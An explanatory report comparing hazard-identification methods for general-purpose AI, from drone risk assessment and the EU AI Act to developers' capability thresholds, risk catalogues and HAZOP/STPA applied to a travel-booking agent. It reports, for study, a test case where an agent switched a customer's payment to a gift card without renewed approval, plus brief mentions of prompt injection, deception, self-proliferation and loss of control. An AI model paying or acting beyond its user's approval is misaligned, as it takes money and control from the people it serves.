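Strangers at the visitor centre can type anything and see the reply, and some may be malicious. These answers indicate a risk of prompt injection, in which someone writes an input that makes the model ignore its instructions. The second questionnaire covers whether the model's maker screened the training data for abusive content. If the documentation contains no answer, the researchers would flag abusive output as a potential risk, since there is no evidence against it. Reviewers then use the description of the visitor centre to decide which flagged risks are relevant.

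This method is easier to carry out than Khlaaf's, but it is more limited because it selects from a catalogue. It would not flag the out-of-date path information unless the catalogue already included something similar, though a reviewer might still notice the problem while reading the project owner's description. The researchers also set aside risks to jobs, communities and the environment, which they could not assign to any part of the system. They recommend their method only as part of a broader process.

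### How aviation assesses drones

Like a general-purpose AI model, a drone has many possible uses. The same drone can film a wedding, inspect a power line or carry medicine to an island, and its manufacturer may not know which it will do. European rules therefore classify the flight, not just the aircraft. Low-risk flights in the "open" category need no prior authorisation. Operators in the "specific" category, where the risk is higher, usually need an authorisation based on a risk assessment. The riskiest flights, such as those carrying passengers, require certification much like that for crewed aircraft.

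The main method is the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), developed by the Joint Authorities for Rulemaking on Unmanned Systems, an international group of aviation regulators. The operator first writes a concept of operations, which describes the drone, crew, place, height and procedures. The operator then rates two risks. Ground risk depends on the drone's size and speed and the number of people below it, and air risk depends on how likely it is to meet other aircraft. Measures such as keeping people out of the area can reduce these ratings. The two ratings together give a level from I to VI, which determines how much evidence the operator must provide that the crew, equipment and procedures are adequate.

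Regulators have already defined operating conditions for some common drone flights. Under a European standard scenario, an operator can submit a declaration instead of applying for an authorisation if the flight meets published conditions. One scenario covers flights within the pilot's sight, over ground that the operator controls and no higher than 120 metres. Regulators have also published predefined risk assessments for other common operations. Operators using these must still apply for an authorisation, but the application is shorter.

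An AI developer could copy this arrangement. For example, it might publish a scenario for summarising internal documents, which would apply only if employees could open the originals and the model could not send anything outside the company. Customers who met those conditions could rely on the developer's hazard register. A customer with an unusual use would write its own description, so most of the work on unusual uses would go to the people who know them best.

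The main obstacle is that SORA covers far fewer ways of causing harm than a general-purpose model presents. It mainly addresses operations that go out of control and could kill someone on the ground or in another aircraft. A drone operator can measure height, speed and the number of people below, but a model developer has no comparable way to measure how much a customer's employees will trust a summary or what they will do after reading it.

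### How law draws the boundary

The EU AI Act also starts from a system's "intended purpose", which it defines as the use its provider intends, including the context and conditions stated in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. It treats AI as high-risk when its purpose is, for example, to select job applicants or grade students, or when it serves as a safety component in some regulated products.

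A provider of a high-risk system must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when people use the system as intended. The provider must also evaluate the risks that may emerge under "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which is use outside the intended purpose that could result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. The term covers more than malicious use. For example, the provider of a tool that ranks job applicants might foresee that a busy manager will reject everyone below tenth place without reading their applications.

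Providers of general-purpose models have separate duties that apply whatever the customer's purpose, and providers of the most capable models have further duties. The EU's Code of Practice sets these out in more detail. If a customer gives a general-purpose system a high-risk purpose, the customer takes on the duties of a provider. The party closest to the use then makes the assessment, but it may lack information about the system. The original provider normally has to supply technical documentation, but can avoid this by clearly stating that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one.

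The duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. As adopted in 2024, the Act set start dates of August 2026 for most high-risk uses and August 2027 for AI in regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Providers can check the dates in force in the consolidated text of the Act.

The voluntary framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) starts similarly, with organisations describing why they are developing a system, who has a stake in it and what is particular to its setting. As Ziosi and colleagues describe, NIST also provides for use-case profiles, which adapt the framework to sectors such as finance or healthcare. NIST's 2024 profile for generative AI, however, is cross-sectoral and organised around 12 risks. A profile for each use would have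 been more specific, but the number of possible uses has no obvious limit.

### How much use a few boundaries would cover

Use-case scoping would be manageable if a few uses accounted for most of what people do, as they seem to at first sight. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) found in *How People Use ChatGPT* that practical guidance, seeking information and writing made up nearly 80% of ChatGPT conversations. Their sample contained about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025, according to the HBS AI Institute.

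These categories are too broad to serve as boundaries. "Practical guidance" includes tutoring as well as personal advice and everyday tasks, so it would help an assessor little more than "general assistance" would. Narrower categories describe a use better but cover less of the total. In January 2026 Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, reported more than 3,000 distinct work tasks in its sample, and the ten most common accounted for 24% of conversations. In a second report in March, Anthropic (2026) found that the top ten's share had fallen to 19%. In a third report, Anthropic (2026) sorted conversations by what Claude produced, and those categories fall in between.

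| How the study divides use | Largest categories | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Broad topic (ChatGPT) | Practical guidance, seeking information, writing | Nearly 80% |
| Type of output (Claude) | Explanations, documents and reports, guidance | 43% |
| Work task (Claude) | The ten most common tasks | 19% |

Even a precise description of the output omits much of the context. When people use Claude's chat and office-work products to produce a blog post or article, the median conversation has 13 rounds. When they use Claude Code, an agent designed mainly for programming, the median session for the same task has one human prompt. Someone has many chances to notice a false statement over 13 rounds, but someone who sends one prompt may see it only in the finished article. The two uses therefore need different assessments, even though their output is the same.

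The mix of uses also changes quickly. Over about a year, seeking information grew from 14% to 24% of ChatGPT use while writing fell from 36% to 24%, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026) reports that work-related messages on consumer accounts fell steadily from July 2024 to December 2025. On Claude, personal use rose from 35% to 42% between November 2025 and February 2026, and coursework fell from 19% to 12%, partly because some students were on holiday.

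Some changes in use follow the calendar. Personal use of Claude rises from around 35% on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, when people more often ask for emotional support, medical information and investment advice. Just before the US tax deadline in April 2026, tax questions were about eight times as common as on an average day in May. An assessor who sampled only weekdays in May would underestimate all of these uses.

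Other changes follow new features or growing familiarity. After OpenAI released a new image generator in April 2026, multimedia rose to 7.8% of ChatGPT messages worldwide and more than 10% in Brazil and Colombia, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that within six months of signing up, people had doubled the number of distinct tasks they had tried.

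Some evidence suggests that the list of uses is more stable than their shares. Almost all the work tasks in Anthropic's February sample had appeared in earlier samples, so an assessor who had covered the earlier tasks would have had few to add. But Anthropic sorted the conversations using O*NET, a US database of occupational tasks, so a use with no entry there could not show up as new. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a later paper with the same main title as the one by Chatterji and colleagues, used standard categories but also grouped conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan without a preset list. The second method found religious questions, ways to earn money online, and self-reflection, which the standard categories had hidden under general headings.

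Public data is thinnest for some of the uses that most need a boundary. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) excludes company accounts and the coding agent Codex (not the 2021 model of the same name), so it probably understates business and technical use. Anthropic does report on use through its API, where the shares of automated sales outreach and of automated trading and market operations each at least doubled in three months. The trading and market work included monitoring positions and proposing investments.

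Coverage is also a poor measure of safety, because the most common uses are not necessarily the most hazardous. On a service with 2.5 billion messages a day, a use that makes up 0.01% of them accounts for 250,000 messages a day. A developer that assessed uses in order of popularity might take years to reach it. Ranking uses by potential harm would be more sensible, but the developer would already need to know something about the hazards.

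### Boundaries narrower than real use

The person who draws the boundary often has a reason to make it small, because a narrower description means fewer hazards to assess, fewer controls to pay for and, under some laws, fewer duties. If the visitor centre describes its assistant as "for opening hours and ticket prices only", the register will no longer include the closed cliff path, but visitors will still ask about walks. Ziosi and colleagues warn that companies may describe their systems strategically to avoid stricter rules.

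A boundary can also exclude people the system affects. A standard on well-being and autonomous systems, cited by Ziosi and colleagues, lists many groups with a stake in self-driving cars, including pedestrians, taxi unions and parking enforcers as well as drivers and passengers. An assessor who considered only the car's users would miss most of them.

The law usually addresses this problem through the concept of foreseeable misuse, and usage data strengthens that approach. If a chatbot provider's own statistics show that medical questions increase every weekend, it can hardly call those questions unforeseeable. Monitoring can also reveal uses nobody expected, but only after they have begun. Methods for anticipating misuse remain immature, according to Ziosi and colleagues, and most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically.

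Another reply is that the operator can make the system stay inside its boundary. Under SORA, a drone operator defines the volume of air in which the drone will fly and must show that a probable failure will not take it outside. Depending on the risk, this may require a system that ends the flight if the drone leaves that volume. The visitor centre could similarly restrict what its assistant can do, but some limits are much easier to enforce than others.

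| Limit | How the visitor centre could enforce it | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Tools and data | Give the model read-only access to selected web pages | Someone later connects the booking system |
| Users | Offer the assistant only on a screen inside the building | Staff put the same assistant on the website |
| Topics | Filter out questions unrelated to the visit | The filter misreads a question, or a visitor rewords it |
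| Purpose | State the permitted purpose on the screen | Visitors ignore the notice |

The first two limits depend on ordinary software and equipment outside the model, so they hold however the model behaves, and an inspector can check them. Topics are harder to limit because the filter has to interpret language, often with another model that makes its own mistakes. No instrument comparable to a drone's satellite receiver can show whether a visitor who asks about the cliff path is planning a walk or just curious about the view.

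Developers have reason to define boundaries by affordances wherever possible, because software can enforce them. For example, software can enforce "the model cannot issue refunds," but compliance with "the model gives only general information about refunds" depends on how the model words each answer. Limits on affordances do not help much when the answer itself causes harm, as when someone follows bad medical advice. They also cannot guarantee human review, because an employee who is required to approve each refund can click "approve" without reading the request.

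## Lists of dangerous capabilities and catalogues of known risks

A developer that does not know how people will use its model can still identify the abilities that the worst uses would require. For example, someone who wanted to kill thousands of people with a model's help might need it to correct mistakes in the production of a virus. The developer can test for such abilities before it has any customers, using worst-case tests that assume a hostile operating context.

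*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known early example of this approach. It lists nine dangerous capabilities: cyber-offence, deception, persuasion and manipulation, political strategy, acquiring weapons, long-term planning, AI development, situational awareness (a model's knowledge of what it is and whether it is being tested) and self-proliferation (spreading copies of itself beyond its developer's control). The paper proposes treating a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be sufficient for extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it pursues harmful aims itself. It also calls for separate tests of a model's propensity to cause harm, and acknowledges that evaluators could miss unanticipated routes to harm.

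AI companies soon tied such tests to decisions about their models. Anthropic's first policy dates from September 2023 (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI followed in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. These policies set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the company thinks a model needs stronger safeguards.

### One capability, from harm to test

A capability list takes four steps:

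1. Choose a severe harm.
2. Work out what ability would enable it.
3. Set a threshold for that ability.
4. Test whether the model reaches the threshold.

OpenAI's treatment of cyberattacks is a good example, because the company had to act on it in August 2026. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. An attack on military or industrial systems might do that. The attacker would need to find and exploit zero-day flaws, so called because the software's makers do not know about them and have had no days to fix them.

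OpenAI then set two thresholds.

| Level | What the model can do | What OpenAI's 2025 text requires |
|---|---|---|
| High | Automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice | Security controls; safeguards against misuse before external release; safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use |
| Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack from a general goal | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |

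OpenAI's staff try to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of a model by testing a version that almost never refuses, with the highest settings and the best available supporting software. They run automated tests first, each with a score chosen in advance as a warning sign. If the results are unclear, the company can order a "deep dive", such as an attempt by outside experts to get dangerous help from the model. An internal Safety Advisory Group weighs the evidence and makes a recommendation to the company's leaders.

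On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model it had not yet released. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of test results and expert advice. It restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including during training. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new security requirements and continued the rest.

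The tests showed that cyberattacks, which had been on OpenAI's list since 2023, had become an urgent hazard, and the company had a response ready. But the search for hazards took place in the first step, when someone decided which harms to start from. The other three steps cannot add a harm that was left out.

### What three developers list

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind build similar products but do not list all the same dangers. The table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) with OpenAI's framework and the third version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*.

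| Area | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Two thresholds, for known and novel weapons | Tracked | Threshold |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | No threshold | Under research | Grouped with biological and chemical weapons |
| Cyberattacks | No threshold | Tracked | Threshold |
| Automated AI research | Threshold | Tracked | Thresholds |
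| Models acting against their developers' wishes | Threshold for high-stakes settings | Under research | Exploratory |
| Manipulation of people | No threshold | Removed | Threshold |

Much of the difference comes from the rules for admitting an entry. OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

- Plausible: someone can trace a causal path from the capability to a severe harm.
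- Measurable: tests can follow the capability closely.
- Severe: the harm meets the definition above.
- Net new: people could not already cause the harm at that scale or cost with the tools of 2021.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: the harm is felt at once, or nobody can feasibly prevent it once it is under way.

The second criterion is reasonable for a testing programme but odd for a hazard register. An airline that could not measure a hazard would be expected to keep it in the register and mark it as poorly understood. In 2025, however, OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons from its tracked categories to its research categories, partly because no one can fully study nuclear weapons development without classified information. It also judged that nuclear risks were likely to be much more severe, and promised to prioritise research on them. The company still trains its models to refuse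 requests for help with these weapons.

OpenAI removed persuasion in the same update, saying that it did not fit the definition of severe harm and that many of the remedies lay with society at large. Five months later, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation. To set its thresholds, it analyses the main foreseeable paths to a severe harm, then identifies the minimum abilities a model would need to play a part in them. The companies disagreed about whether manipulation could cause severe enough harm and whether a test before release was the right way to deal with it. Neither had made a new discovery in the meantime about how persuasive models were.

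Manipulation has since returned to one of OpenAI's lists. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the EU. It includes harmful manipulation but describes the company's approach as "exploratory" and sets no levels for it. It also sets a much lower bar for severe harm, which includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. The financial bar in OpenAI's first document, which covers the same models, is hundreds of times higher.

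Anthropic's own policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, although its proposal for legislation names offensive cyber operations as one of four risks that large developers should be legally required to address, alongside biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. Anthropic describes all four as severe, difficult to reverse and plausible in the near term. The policy covers only the most severe potential harms, such as threats to humanity's existence, and the company handles other misuse under separate rules. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi understands the argument that cyberattacks may not be catastrophic enough on their own, but finds the exclusion odd and thinks that developers have to deal with cyberattacks in practice.

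### How a threshold changes

Anthropic keeps a public log of its changes, so readers can follow an entry over several years. In October 2024 the company added a threshold for models that could significantly advance AI development. It also demoted autonomous replication, meaning a model's ability to copy itself and survive without help, from a threshold to a "checkpoint" that would only prompt further study, because it had decided that its original level did not justify stronger safeguards. In March 2025 it split the AI research entry in two and added an entry for weapons programmes run by states with moderate resources. A complete rewrite followed in February 2026, and the company has revised the AI research entry twice since.

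The concern behind that entry is speed. If models did the work of AI researchers, every other danger on the list might arrive before anyone was ready for it. Under the current text, Anthropic will consider the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It will also consider the threshold met if AI progress accelerates dramatically for reasons that probably include automation. "Dramatically" means double the rate of progress, and the policy gives an example of what that involves. Suppose that in a normal year computing power grows threefold and algorithms become three times as efficient:

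normal year: 3 × 3 = 9 times

double the rate: 9 × 9 = 81 times

A doubled rate therefore means two years' progress in one, not a doubling of researchers' productivity, which would probably have a smaller effect because research also needs computing power.

The July 2026 revision dealt with a harder case. Suppose progress without AI's help had slowed to threefold a year, and AI tools brought it back up to ninefold. AI would have doubled the rate, since two years of threefold progress would now take one, but the overall pace would look normal. Anthropic decided this would not meet the threshold, because the pace might stay constant. The company admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

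Testing also became difficult. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that it could no longer rule out that a model had reached its earlier AI research threshold without making more subjective judgements than it would like. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that by August Anthropic was even less confident about an unreleased model, because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases" in ability. When every new model gets nearly full marks on a test, the results cannot show which model is more dangerous.

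On 10 November 2026 the company announced that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, rather than on anything it had observed in current ones. A document dated the day before had concluded, with some uncertainty, that the company's newest released model did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible, since one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research. But the entry originally described something a model could do, and it has become a forecast about a company that no test of a single model can settle.

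These revisions resemble the upkeep of a hazard register, with an owner, a record of changes and a reason for most of them. But the company that writes an entry also bears the burden of meeting it. In May 2026 Anthropic revised its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons, which now depends on whether a model can substitute for scarce human experts. Anthropic said it made the change to track the threat more closely. thezvi objects that the new wording excludes other ways a model could help. Both may be right, and an outsider who has not seen the underlying analysis cannot easily tell.

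### The EU Code of Practice

EU law gives companies less freedom over where to start. The Code of Practice is a voluntary way for providers to comply with the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models. Its *Safety & Security Chapter*, published by the European Commission, applies to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations has such risk. The experts who led the drafting assumed that about 5 to 15 providers would have duties for these models, but warned that hundreds of models might soon exceed the threshold.

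Identifying risks is the subject of Commitment 2. Measure 2.1 requires a provider to identify risks in two ways. One is an open search:

1. The provider compiles a list of risks that could stem from the model, based on five types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It draws on general research, information about this model and similar ones, reports of incidents and near misses, and anything relevant that the EU's AI Office has communicated.
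2. It analyses the nature and sources of each risk. For example, it considers whether the harm would spread quickly or be difficult to reverse.
3. It decides which of these risks are systemic.

The other is a fixed list of four specified risks, which every signatory must include whatever its own search finds:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or accidents
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
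- cyber offence
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make important decisions.

The provider then develops scenarios for each systemic risk.

Appendix 1 contains the five types and the four specified risks. Its list of sources is broader than anything in the companies' own frameworks.

| Kind of source | Some of the Code's examples |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | Offensive cyber abilities, automating AI research, long-term planning, using tools |
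| Propensities | Making up facts, discriminatory bias, unreliable performance, resisting changes to its goals |
| Affordances and other circumstances | Access to tools, the level of human oversight, the number of users, how the provider releases the model |

A provider that took the open search seriously could find hazards that no capability threshold would reveal. It might start from public health, notice that millions of people ask its model about medicines, and trace a risk to unreliable performance combined with a lack of human oversight. However, the provider also decides whether that risk counts as systemic. OpenAI's governance framework describes a broad process that draws on academics, industry bodies and governments, and ends with the four categories that the Code specifies. OpenAI may have searched thoroughly and found nothing else that qualified, but its list is not evidence of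 this, because a provider that had hardly searched would publish the same one.

The Commission gained the power to enforce the Act's duties on these models on 2 August 2026, a year after those duties began to apply. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, require a provider to reduce a systemic risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the EU market. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Act itself requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks, including their sources, so a company that has not signed the Code must show in some other way that it does this.

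### Catalogues of known risks

Lists of dangerous capabilities are short because they start from a few severe harms. A risk catalogue is a published list of known AI risks that an assessor can use as a checklist, and it usually starts from existing literature.

The largest catalogue of known risks is the AI Risk Repository, which Slattery, Saeri and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and elsewhere released in 2024. They screened more than 17,000 records and asked experts for suggestions to find 43 documents that classify AI risks, then extracted 777 risks from them. They sorted each risk by whether a person or an AI system was responsible, whether the harm was intentional, and whether it arose before or after release. They also sorted the risks by subject into seven domains, such as misinformation and privacy, and 23 subdomains. By the end of 2025, the repository had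 grown to more than 1,700 risks from 74 documents.

NIST's profile for generative AI, *AI 600-1*, is much shorter. NIST chose its 12 risks with input from a public working group of about 2,500 members and from public comments, and suggested more than 200 actions for managing them. The risks range from help with weapons to environmental damage. One is "confabulation", NIST's term for false content that a model states confidently. A first reading of NIST's list would therefore turn up the entry "the model states a wrong figure in a confident tone", although none of the three companies has a threshold for it.

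Gipiškis and colleagues (2024) compiled a third catalogue for the AI Standards Lab, a non-profit that helps to write technical standards. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards for General-Purpose AI Systems* covers the development, training and deployment of models. It lists conditions that could lead to harm and possible ways of managing them, so it is closer to a hazard register than a list of harms would be. The catalogue is in the public domain so that people writing standards can copy entries directly.

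Slattery and colleagues also checked how much of the combined list each source covered. The average document mentioned 34% of the 23 subdomains (about eight), and the most comprehensive mentioned 70% (sixteen). Nearly a quarter of the documents mentioned less than 20% (four at most). An assessor who relied on a single published classification would probably miss most of the subdomains that others had identified.

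Low coverage is not always an oversight, because many of the 43 documents were deliberately narrow. A classification of language model risks, for example, would not be expected to include robots. A document also counts as covering a subdomain even if it mentions only one risk there. Most importantly, the 23 subdomains come from the documents themselves, so even 100% coverage could leave out risks that none of the documents identified.

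The number of risks in the repository more than doubled, but the number of subdomains rose only from 23 to 24, with the addition of risks from several AI systems interacting. Researchers may have already found nearly all the main kinds of risk, or the subdomains may be too broad for the count to reflect new ones. "Lack of capability or robustness", for example, could cover almost any new failure, including failures quite unlike those already listed.

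A large catalogue also takes work to use. At an hour per entry, 1,700 entries would occupy one person for most of a working year, and the assessor would have to start again for a different use. Many entries overlap, which reduces the work, but the catalogue does not rank them. An assessor of the software that prints pharmacy labels would soon find an entry about false information, but none about a scanner that loses a decimal point.

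### What a threshold leaves out

A capability test does not directly measure how severe or likely harm would be. The skills used in cyberattacks also help defenders find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them. Two models with equal scores can pose very different risks if one company checks its users and the other lets anyone download its model.

OpenAI deals with some of this after a model crosses a threshold, when it assesses the safeguards and estimates the remaining risk. The capability test therefore filters which risks get a full assessment. This is sensible as long as no important risk falls below the threshold. But a weaker model with no safeguards and millions of users might be more dangerous than a stronger one that a company guards closely, and only the stronger one would cross the threshold.

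Affordances get less attention than capabilities, though the companies do consider them. OpenAI tests a model again after a significant change in its deployment, such as publishing its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. One of Anthropic's four thresholds depends on use as well as ability. It applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets, which for now mostly means systems inside AI companies. The EU Code asks providers to consider the software that others will build the model into, as far as they can foresee it. But all of these measures depend on what the developer can see. When the shop in the earlier example lets its model issue refunds, it changes the model's affordances without changing anything that the developer would test.

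Harms from incompetence are a more serious gap. A capability threshold is triggered when a model becomes good at something, whereas a wrong drug dose comes from a model that is bad at something, or good enough that the pharmacist has stopped checking. The rules for admitting entries make it hard to add such harms. Take a chatbot with 2.5 billion messages a day, and suppose that one message in ten million leads to a serious injury. This rate is invented, and it would be very difficult to detect:

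2,500,000,000 ÷ 10,000,000 = 250 injuries a day, or about 91,000 a year

That is far more than the "thousands" in OpenAI's definition of severe harm. Yet the injuries would probably fail two of the definition's five criteria, because people already get bad medical advice without AI and OpenAI could correct the model once it noticed the problem. They would also fail the test in OpenAI's governance framework, which requires 50 deaths in a single incident. OpenAI and Anthropic both have other policies for less severe harms, so their staff may well be working on the problem of wrong doses. But those policies do not commit either company to test for a specified level of danger and hold back a model that reaches it.

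Even for the abilities on the list, tests give only a lower bound, as OpenAI acknowledges. The number of attempts alone can make a large difference. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task 5% of the time, and that each attempt is independent of the others:

chance of at least one success in 10 attempts = 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

chance of at least one success in 100 attempts = 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99%

Testers who stopped after ten attempts would more likely than not see no successes, but an attacker who made a hundred attempts and could tell which one had worked would almost certainly get what they wanted.

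High scores can mislead too. OpenAI notes that some of its tests can help rule out that a model has reached a new threshold but cannot establish that it has. A model may answer every written question about laboratory work and still be little help to someone working in a laboratory. Because neither low nor high scores are conclusive, companies must use judgement to decide whether a model has reached a threshold. They increasingly conclude only that they "cannot rule out" that it has, which is cautious but less informative, since the model could be just below the threshold or far above it.

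A long list also adds to the misleading sense of completeness that Koessler and Schuett warned about. A reader who sees 1,700 entries may assume that they cover every risk, although models have since failed in ways that the lists did not include. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) handles this better than most by making "Threat modeling is sufficient" one of eight explicit claims in its argument about misaligned models. This lets a reviewer ask for evidence that the list is long enough.

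### Why start with the worst harms

Defenders of capability lists can accept most of these criticisms. A company has a limited number of people who can test whether a model can help with biological weapons, so it makes sense for them to focus on the worst potential harms. The aviation industry learned much of what it knows about safety from accidents, but irreversible harms such as engineered pandemics have to be looked for before they happen, even if the search is crude.

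Unlike use-case scoping, capability testing can also start before anyone names a use for the model. OpenAI put cyberattacks on its list more than two years before it had a model that might reach the Critical level. When Astra's results arrived, the company could compare them with a definition it had already written, rather than decide what counted as dangerous while a product was waiting for release.

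This defence justifies well the order in which a developer looks for hazards, but it gives no reason to stop after the first few. The 91,000 injuries in the example above would deserve priority on the same grounds as a single disaster of that size. A developer could check its own short list against a catalogue with little effort, by going through the repository's 24 subdomains and writing down who is responsible for each one or why the company has left it out.

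## Structured hazard analysis with guidewords, control loops and system aspects

Capability lists and risk catalogues contain only what somebody has already written down. Structured hazard analysis gives analysts a method for finding new hazards. They describe the system in a set form, then ask the same questions about every part, including parts that seem harmless. For example, an empty row marked "early" may lead an analyst to consider a hazard they would otherwise have missed, such as a computer paying a bill too soon.

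Each method needs a different description of the system. HAZOP needs a statement of what each part should do, and STPA needs a map of who controls what. Aspect-oriented hazard analysis, which Wisakanto and colleagues designed for general-purpose AI, needs a description of the system's abilities, knowledge and connections, and of the areas of life it could affect.

Suppose a travel company builds an agent on a general-purpose model. The agent can search for flights and hotels, book and cancel them, charge a customer's saved card and email an itinerary. A customer asks for an economy return flight from Manchester to Lisbon for no more than £400. The company requires the agent to get the customer's approval of the final price before it pays.

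### Guidewords and a design intent

HAZOP, short for hazard and operability study, comes from the chemical industry. Analysts divide a process into parts, such as a length of pipe, and write down what each part should do, which is called its design intent. They then combine the intent with guidewords such as "no", "more" and "late". For a pipe that should carry cooling water, they would consider "no flow" and ask what could block the pipe, what would overheat and whether anyone would notice.

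For the travel agent's payment step, the intent might be: "After the customer approves the final price, the agent buys one return ticket that matches the request and charges the approved card once."

| Guideword | Deviation | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|
| No | The agent reports a booking but never completes it | The customer reaches the airport without a ticket |
| More | It buys two tickets, or one for £600 | The customer cannot pay the rent |
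| Part of | It books only the outbound flight | The customer pays far more for a late return |
| As well as | It adds insurance nobody asked for | The customer pays for something useless |
| Other than | It uses the wrong airport or the wrong card | The customer misses the flight, or an employer pays for a holiday |
| Early | It pays before the customer approves the price | The customer owns a non-refundable ticket for the wrong week |
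| Late | It pays after the fare has risen | The trip costs more than the customer agreed to |

A usable intent has to be more detailed than this. *AGIBenchmark* (2026), a test of AI agents, includes a trip-booking task that shows how much detail is possible. The outbound train must arrive before 13:00, every change must allow at least 12 minutes, and new spending must not exceed 290. The agent must also never hold two tickets for the same direction, even briefly, and the spending it reports must match the true figure to within 0.01. With limits this specific, an analyst can apply the guideword "less" to the 12-minute minimum and identify a missed train as a possible result, which would be hard to do with "a convenient connection".

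*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) lists several mistakes of this kind that agents made in booking tests. One agent put every flight in business class after the customer had asked to keep the return in economy. Another booked a round trip between New York and San Francisco after stating that the return would start from Seattle. Others went over the customer's budget or used the wrong payment method. An analyst using the guidewords "more" and "other than" could have anticipated all four errors without running a test. Newer models probably make fewer of them.

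HAZOP is weaker when the agent does exactly what the intent describes. *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026) includes a misuse case in which a travel-booking agent uses a stolen credit card to book flights for a fugitive. If the agent buys the right ticket and charges the card once, it has not deviated from the intent. An analyst would find this hazard only if the intent specified whose card the agent may charge.

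Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from components instead. Analysts list the ways each component can fail and work out how each failure would affect the whole system. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adapts the method to AI, matching each failure with its likely causes, the signals that would reveal it and the controls that could limit it. In the travel agent, the flight-search tool might time out, an airline might change its data format, or the model might invent a flight number.

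However, *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026) found that failures in agents rarely stayed within a single component. The study collected 13,602 closed issues and merged code changes from 40 software repositories and examined 385 faults in depth. Harm can also occur when every component works as designed, and STPA was a response to that problem.

### Control loops

Engineers have used STPA for aircraft and cars, and *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) cites recent applications to the most advanced AI models. The method has four steps:

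1. List the losses and hazards, and set the system's boundary.
2. Draw the control structure, which shows the controllers, what they control, the actions they can take and the feedback they receive.
3. Ask how each control action could be unsafe.
4. Work out the scenarios in which that could happen.

For the travel agent, the losses might include a customer's money, a missed funeral and the exposure of passport details. A controller can be a person, an organisation or a piece of software, and a simple control structure has three controllers.

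| Controller | What it controls | Control actions | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel company | The agent | Sets spending limits, grants or removes tools | Logs, complaints |
| Customer | The agent | Makes a request, approves a purchase | Price summary, itinerary |
| Agent | Booking and payment systems | Books, cancels, charges the card | Fares, confirmations, error messages |

In step 3, the analyst considers four ways each control action could be unsafe. Here they are for "charges the card".

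| Type | Unsafe control action |
|---|---|
| Not provided | The agent does not pay before the airline releases the seat, although the customer believes the trip is booked |
| Provided | The agent charges a card that the customer did not approve |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The agent charges the card before the customer sees the final price |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The agent pays for two members of a family of four and then stops |

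Step 4 identifies the causes. The agent may misunderstand the situation, or feedback may be missing or go to the wrong controller. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) documents a case with an airline agent running on Kimi-K2-Thinking. The agent repeatedly offered to let customers pay for flight changes with a certificate. When the booking system rejected the certificate, the agent switched to a gift card without asking again. The customer would have had no record of authorising that payment, yet the test scored the task as a success.

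HAZOP would also find the wrong payment method, under the guideword "other than". But the control structure shows that the rejection reached the agent and not the customer, whose approval should have controlled the payment. It also suggests a remedy, which is to have the payment system refuse any method that is not in the customer's latest approval.

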